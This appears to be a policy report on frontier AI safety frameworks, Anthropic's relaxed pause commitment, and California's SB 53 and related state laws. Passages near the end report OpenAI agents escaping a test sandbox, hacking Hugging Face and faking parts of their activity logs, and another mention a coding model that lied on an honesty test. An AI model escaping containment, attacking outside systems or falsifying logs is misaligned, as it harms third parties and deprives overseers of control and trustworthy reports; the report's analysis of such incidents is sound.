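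Anthropic told investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Whether or not it is fair, this perception matters because a penalty encourages compliance only if a company expects worse treatment for breaking the rules than for keeping them. If developers come to believe that punishment depends on their relations with the administration, the threat of it will give them little reason to keep their promises, whether they are in favour or not.

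## Safety frameworks at AI companies: copying a rival's promises and relaxing them

AI companies have also published longer promises of their own, called safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and by late 2025 twelve companies had frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its framework's best-known promise, which was to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models.

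### Who copied whom

Anthropic wrote its policy as a series of if-then rules. For example, if a model became able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company had to add stricter safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, followed on 17 May 2024. Anthropic (2026) attributes both frameworks to its own example and says they appeared within a few months, although Google DeepMind's took eight.

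Before hosting the AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore had a government request to respond to as well as a rival's example to follow.

Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks before a third summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

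Most of the other nine companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, published their frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit. The governments' deadline probably explains the timing, since companies that were only copying one another would be unlikely to have clustered around that date. But missing the deadline carried no penalty, and six of the sixteen original signatories, including IBM and Mistral, were not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the research group METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

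METR found that the frameworks had much the same parts. Companies set capability thresholds, protect model weights from theft, restrict what a released model will do, and make someone responsible for the policy. The Seoul commitments included thresholds and internal accountability, so companies could have taken those parts from there. But the commitments did not list particular dangers, and most companies chose the same few, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies may have copied each other, but the White House had also named biological and cyber dangers in 2023, and the companies consult many of the same experts.

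Anthropic also followed a rival when it added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, five months after Google DeepMind had published one. Governments copied the threshold structure of existing frameworks in the Seoul commitments, so a company that followed those commitments was indirectly following Anthropic. The dates and texts suggest that the earliest frameworks owed more to a rival's example, that governments prompted most of the later ones, and that companies borrowed the contents from one another.

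Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one way companies put pressure on their peers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no example, and the story makes his company look good. But if he is right, rivals mostly hear about practices that job candidates have noticed, and few candidates read a framework's fine print.

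### What the companies did not copy

SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. SaferAI calculated that a company would score 52% if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice written in any of the twelve frameworks.

The combined score can be so much higher because the frameworks have different strengths. Two companies that each met a different half of the criteria would score 50% each and 100% combined. All of these practices were already public, in documents that rivals' policy teams had surely read. The median company could have nearly tripled its score by copying them, and even the highest scorer could have gained 17 points.

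The companies evidently copied only the kind of document and its outline. Adding a chapter on thresholds is easy, whereas a numerical limit on acceptable risk could one day delay a product. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since companies sell different products and may reasonably disagree with SaferAI about what a good framework contains. Copying also could not have earned them the remaining 48 points on the scale, because no company had written anything better to copy.

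SaferAI graded the companies' written promises, and most of the evidence on whether they keep them comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, in which it admitted to several lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

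To comply with its framework, Anthropic also developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned on these stricter safeguards in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. Some other companies introduced similar classifiers. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have built its classifiers without the framework, but they show that the company acted on the framework's requirements.

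### What the pause commitment said

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the policy institute GovAI, compares the old and new policies. They write that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. The company also described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

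An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the capability thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if the stricter safeguards were in place. If the company could not implement those safeguards immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. A pause was for cases where these interim measures would not be enough.

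Anthropic also put an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, it said, it would invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. The pause commitment was therefore conditional on rivals' behaviour by October 2024, sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it.

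Anthropic made smaller changes along the way. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025, the same month it switched on the stricter safeguards, it stopped requiring its security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users.

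### When Anthropic still promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company plans to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It had earlier presented security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states as its own future standard. That standard is now an industry recommendation that the company "cannot commit to following" alone.

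The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The table sets out the appendix from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The last two rows of the table describe situations for which Anthropic makes no promise.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | What Anthropic promises |
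|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards | No delay |
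| It cannot tell how far along its competitors are or how good their safeguards are | Its best judgment, but no delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor uses and Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model to do so.

A close race between companies that keep their security measures secret would usually fall in the last two rows. Even when Anthropic has a clear lead, its promise lasts only until a rival catches up.

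In April 2026, after readers questioned the new text, Anthropic added that it could still pause in other circumstances. In version 3.4 it went slightly further, stating that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases outside the appendix. Any company is free to pause, so this adds little that outsiders could hold it to.

Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable, and it has revised the definition twice since February. Under the July version, a model qualifies only if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, the company would look for two normal years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall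 progress was steady or slowing.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, according to the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

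It is unclear whether the appendix now applies, because Anthropic has not said which future models the appendix covers or when the company expects them. But Anthropic would probably not have to delay anyway. The appendix would require a delay only if the company had clear evidence that rivals such as OpenAI and Google were well behind, or strong evidence that all of them had their risks under control, and it seems unlikely to have either.

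### Anthropic's reasons and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic mainly argues that safety depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

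The company also gave more practical reasons. Tests had not clearly shown whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The company had hoped that governments would step in by the time its models became this capable, but American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. It also cited a RAND study that found the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

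The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. He is glad that the company admitted the change in advance, but thinks it has made future agreements among developers, and between developers and governments, harder to reach. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defended it in his own post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One reader commented there that, in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and asked to be held to it.

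A single recollection is weak evidence, but Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They are less troubled by the change itself, because of the escape clause and because they never thought the company was likely to pause. The critics have a strong case about what Anthropic led people to believe, but a weaker one about the text, which the company had always reserved the right to revise.

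Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement. It had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, so it did not avoid the subject. Still, it relaxed the promise just as it was about to become harder to keep, as a company would if it weighed the burden of keeping its promises.

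The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that on the day Anthropic published the new policy, the defense secretary gave the company until the end of the week to loosen its restrictions on military use. This ultimatum is unlikely to explain the change, because it concerned a separate usage policy and Anthropic must have drafted a rewrite that long well beforehand.

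### What Anthropic added

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with more disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, giving its overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk, which matters because a company can use a model in its own research for months before selling it. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals, and Anthropic publicly grades itself against them.

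Anthropic has met some of these goals. It reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October 2026, nearly three months early. The system was meant to match what hundreds of outside participants in the company's reward programme could find, and Anthropic judged for itself that it did. Mowshowitz, in his second post on the new policy, *Dive Into The Details*, calls the result "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

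Outside review is potentially the most important addition, because it does not depend on Anthropic's assessment of itself. The policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. However, Anthropic relaxed a related rule. In February it promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who held regular clearance, but by July it promised to share them with "at least 200" employees.

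METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but questioned whether they were still below the threshold. Anthropic had said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, according to Zinner, and thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned against that view. Anthropic had not yet declared any model highly capable, so its policy required this review only if the trust asked for one.

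Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published its review. The review may have had some influence, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might "imminently" reach this point. Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential information from METR's text, though METR could disclose that redactions had been made. The declaration rests partly on Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which remain secret. Unlike the chemical makers' auditors, who had checked only procedures, METR publicly disputed one of the company's central conclusions, but it could not make Anthropic delay anything.

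### Clauses that depend on rivals

By the time Anthropic rewrote its policy, its main competitors had similar clauses. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that following its own framework might depend on other developers adopting similar protections. Under Meta's framework of the same month, a model's danger depended on whether it would enable an attack that nobody could carry out without it. If a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's own would no longer meet that test.

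OpenAI set more conditions for relaxing its safety requirements in April 2025. It said it might lower them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

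Anthropic's footnote predates all of these clauses, so its rivals may have copied the exception along with the rules. They may equally have thought of it themselves, since any company's lawyers would see the danger of a promise that binds the company but not its competitors.

Clauses like these make one company's safeguards depend on another's, much as in Granovetter's threshold model of a pact. Suppose five developers will each keep strict safeguards as long as the other four do. If all five start out strict, none has a reason to relax until another does, but under the same conditions none has a reason to tighten if all five start out lax. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's rewrite changed the company's starting point. It used to start with strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals fell short, but it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals do well or if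 it has a clear lead.

The model fits these companies badly in other respects. Granovetter's rioters can see who else is rioting, but a developer cannot inspect a rival's security. Because Anthropic requires strong evidence before matching its competitors, it treats a careful rival that keeps quiet much like a careless one. The model also counts every participant equally, whereas these clauses count only developers near the frontier, and one reckless company among them could be enough to release the rest. Finally, the model assumes that participants are either in or out, but Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it gave up its promise about future ones.

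Anthropic, which had started the practice, also relaxed its promise without waiting for a rival to move, because it expected to end up as the only company keeping it. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless competitors pressed on, "has not yet arisen". In the threshold model, by contrast, firms leave after others have left.

### Whether others followed

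Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding new disclosures. If companies had kept these promises mainly because their peers did, one would expect several to relax them within months. There is no good evidence on whether they did.

It would be a weak test in any case, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already made their safeguards partly conditional on what rivals did and so had less to give up than Anthropic. Semafor reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. A rival that shared this view could have kept its framework unchanged and relied on the exceptions in it. Outsiders would notice only when it released a model that its own rules should have delayed, and they might miss it even then.

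Companies also copied stricter practices in 2026. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI promised the same. Mowshowitz, who praised both commitments, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

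Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, so they can no longer drop theirs. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and can therefore still rewrite its original policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without changing what it has told the state.

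## California's frontier AI law: companies held to rules they write themselves

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. These frameworks were previously voluntary, and developers still decide most of what goes in them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

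### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that number. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", the companies in this group that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

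A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. It must also cover models used only internally. These requirements concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

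When it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. Developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

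The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, materially misleading statements and a company's failure to comply with its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### From custom to duty

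The legislature noted in the act that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that some of them reported too little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. The statute relies more on trust than on checking, since it gives no agency the right to enter a company and test a model.

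SB 53 protects the existence of a large developer's framework far better than its contents. Withdrawing a framework before 2026 would have brought bad publicity and awkward questions from governments, but now it would break the law. A company may still rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If a promise is about to delay a launch, the company can remove the promise first, and the act does not define what counts as a good reason for doing so.

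Earlier versions of the legislation were stricter. Newsom vetoed a predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists provisions of that bill that the new law lacks, including annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. In July 2025 SB 53 still required audits, starting in 2030 to allow time for enough auditors to set up in business, according to a California Assembly analysis. By September the bill no longer required audits. Another California Assembly analysis records that the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million and that some kinds of incident now counted only if they caused actual harm.

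Business groups and OpenAI opposed SB 53, preferring a national policy, while Anthropic supported it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The version that passed required the leading companies to do little that they had not already promised.

### Edelman's account of vague law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman (1992), in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, studied how employers responded to a much older law, the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without detailing how to comply. Employers appointed equal opportunity officers, wrote policies and set up grievance procedures. These measures showed that the employer took the law seriously, whether or not they changed who got hired. Personnel managers and lawyers then spread them from firm to firm, telling executives that they offered protection against lawsuits.

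In later work, Edelman and her colleagues found that federal judges increasingly accepted such arrangements as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether the arrangements worked. Employers had in effect helped decide what the law meant, which Edelman called legal endogeneity. It goes further than decoupling because outsiders lower their standard to what firms already do.

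Under SB 53, this process hardly required the courts, because the legislature adopted the companies' own documents as the standard from the start. The people who interpret the law also move between the state and the firms, as Edelman's personnel specialists moved between employers. *Trust but Verify*, which is meant to guide the law's implementation, had among its writers and advisers one person who now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one now at Anthropic and one now at OpenAI. This isn't improper, and few people know the subject well enough to do such work, but the regulator and the companies are likely to come to share a view of what is reasonable as a result.

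Edelman's argument needs adjusting for SB 53. The judges she studied had to interpret Congress's vague words, but a judge applying SB 53 would often interpret the company's own. That gives a company a reason to be vague that Edelman's employers did not have. Missing a test is a violation if the company promised to run that test before every release, but almost never if it promised only to test "as appropriate".

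### Whether liability made frameworks vaguer

Anthropic offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because it kept its existing safety framework and wrote a second one to comply with the law. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company endorsed SB 53 and published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. She calls the new framework significantly thinner than the earlier Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The state can enforce the new framework, but Anthropic's more detailed promises remain in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

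Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies' lapses, and a company lawyer would probably call the same arrangement ordinary prudence. Readers also lost no information when the second document appeared, since the first was still available. But the arrangement is what one would expect if liability discourages companies from being precise. SB 53 still limits what Anthropic can say in the voluntary policy, because it also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

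xAI's experience shows why a lawyer might advise against exact figures. In August 2025 the company published a framework with an unusually clear rule, that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same release in 2026 could lead to a penalty. A company in that position can make its models more honest or take the number out of its framework, and the second is a good deal cheaper.

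Google's wording was looser, and the company relied on it more. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, with the law in force, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

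That inference may be wrong, but the law does little to help outsiders check it. SB 53 requires new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides which changes are substantial and must explain in its framework how it decides.

The law has probably made frameworks more complete, because large developers must now address internal use and the theft of model weights. At Anthropic, it also seems to have led to a binding document that commits the company to less than its voluntary one does. One company's documents can't establish a trend, but it is a bad sign that this happened at the company whose promises were the most detailed to begin with.

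### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the duty to follow one's own framework came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under the company's Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. Much later in the report, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

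OpenAI argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had intended these safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded it was not ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI's reading is an honest account of what the drafters meant, it has a practical difficulty, because the company also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. A safeguard that applies only once a model has shown that ability might never apply, unless the company treats its own uncertainty as a reason for caution.

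The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making a misleading statement than against a charge of breaking its framework. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but the act has no such excuse for breaking a framework. A judge would first have to decide what the framework required, however, and the attorney general might not want to base the first case under the act on a disputed sentence when the state could win at most $1 million per violation.

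The state took no public enforcement action. The attorney general's office may have looked into it privately, so its silence does not mean that it accepted OpenAI's interpretation. But no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale, and the company's interpretation applies in the meantime. If the state never challenges it, other developers can reasonably conclude that an unclear sentence will be read in their favour.

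### What a $1 million penalty is worth

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million roughly every eight minutes.

| Chance of being caught and penalised | Expected penalty for one violation | Time needed to earn it at $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | 24 seconds |
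| 20% | $200,000 | About a minute and a half |
| 50% | $500,000 | 4 minutes |
| 100% | $1 million | 8 minutes |

Suppose the company's framework requires a test that would delay a model by a week, and the delay would cost the company 1% of that week's revenue. Weekly revenue is $1.25 billion, so the test would cost $12.5 million. A single $1 million penalty is smaller than that even if detection is certain, so under the deterrence rule a purely calculating developer would skip the test. Running the test would be cheaper than skipping it only if the company expected penalties for at least 13 violations with certain detection, or at least 63 with a 20% chance of detection. The act does not say how to count violations, so one broken promise might count as one violation, or as one for each model or each day.

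Deterrence alone should be enough to make companies meet cheap duties, such as keeping frameworks and model reports on their websites. If publishing a framework takes $100,000 of staff time, a company that skips it saves $100,000 and risks $1 million. It would almost certainly be caught, because anyone can see that the document is missing. But deterrence gives a developer almost no reason to run an expensive test if outsiders wouldn't notice that it was skipped.

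For a model that cost $500 million in computing, the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million. The calculating developer would still skip the $12.5 million test the first time, but not the second.

### What the sum leaves out

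California can also sue developers under other laws, and it has already done so. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and brings no separate claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it that testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

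The fines in that case could be even smaller than SB 53's. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents on more than 80 occasions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the fines would total $400,000. It could count many more, such as one for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. An order that slowed the testing of every new model would cost OpenAI far more than the fines.

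Lawsuits also expose documents, because each side can demand the other's relevant records in the stage called discovery. An email about a skipped test could end up with journalists, customers and other plaintiffs. That risk gives a developer a reason to run the tests it promised, but an equally good reason to promise fewer tests and write less about the ones it skips. Four non-profit groups filed their own case that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), seeks court orders instead of damages, so a company could not end the case just by paying.

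A visible failure may also lead to stricter laws for the company and its competitors. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers should have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That is quite close to what happened in the July attack. OpenAI gave up little by asking for a rule that was probably coming anyway, and the rule would place on its rivals the burdens it had already taken on after the attack. Still, OpenAI was asking for a duty that a court could enforce against it.

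All these costs could easily exceed $1 million. But they mostly follow from failures that become public, and the July attack became public because the victim noticed it. If a company quietly shortened a test and nothing went wrong, it would probably face neither the penalty nor the lawsuits.

### Why the July attack was not reportable

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes the office as saying the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

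The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and there is no sign of damage over $1 billion, so none of these three fits.

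The fourth is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception of the developer.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap to the law's express exclusion of the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth category, and it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so one could argue that the exclusion did not apply and that OpenAI should have reported the attack if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Snow's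 office evidently took a different view, and no court has considered the question. Edelman would have recognised this situation, in which an official's reading of an unclear definition becomes the law in practice because nobody contests it.

The version of the bill from a year earlier would probably have covered the attack. A California Senate press release about that version gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The final version kept both ideas but tied them to deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses.

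At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By mid-November 2026 there was no public record of a penalty or lawsuit under the act. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will contain only anonymous totals. Those totals may be close to zero if companies and officials interpret the definitions as they did in August.

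### Audits in other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is also higher than California's, at $3 million for repeated violations, which a company with annual revenue of $65 billion earns in about 24 minutes.

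Illinois made a larger change with SB 315, passed in 2026, which was the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor raises the chance of detection, which matters more than a larger fine when outsiders cannot see the violation. If the auditor catches four out of five skipped tests where the state would have caught one in twenty, the expected penalty is 16 times higher. Under SB 53's maximum fine, the expected penalty would still be only $800,000, so the audit would have to work mainly by informing directors, customers and courts.

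Gallagher doubts that audits will help much while companies write the standards. She argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet. The chemical makers' audits had the same weakness. Gallagher would prefer something like American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, thinks the lack of prescribed standards may be a strength of SB 53, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know what the best standards are. Standards written by a body other than the legislature or the companies could satisfy both of them, but no such body yet exists for AI.

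California moved some way towards an audit requirement in September 2026, when it adopted two laws on auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. The first draft of AB 1405, from 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. The first draft of SB 813, from the same year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models. Neither draft required developers to hire an auditor. Such measures make an audit more trustworthy if a company has one, so they complement the Illinois law more than they copy it.

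### Washington's attempts to override the states

Federal officials and some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI before and after SB 53 passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to hold back state AI laws for years. In September the Federal Communications Commission suggested that it might override such laws, and California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing the idea, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order seeking a single national policy and directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

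Trump's executive order did not repeal SB 53, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them. Illinois passed its audit law the same year.

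The statute has therefore proved fairly durable under political pressure. Nobody yet knows whether developers would keep up the practice without it, because they have had to assume throughout that it would stay in force. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, a document like Anthropic's compliance framework would lose its main purpose, and the company could legally withdraw it. Whether companies kept their voluntary policies would again depend on rivals, customers and staff.

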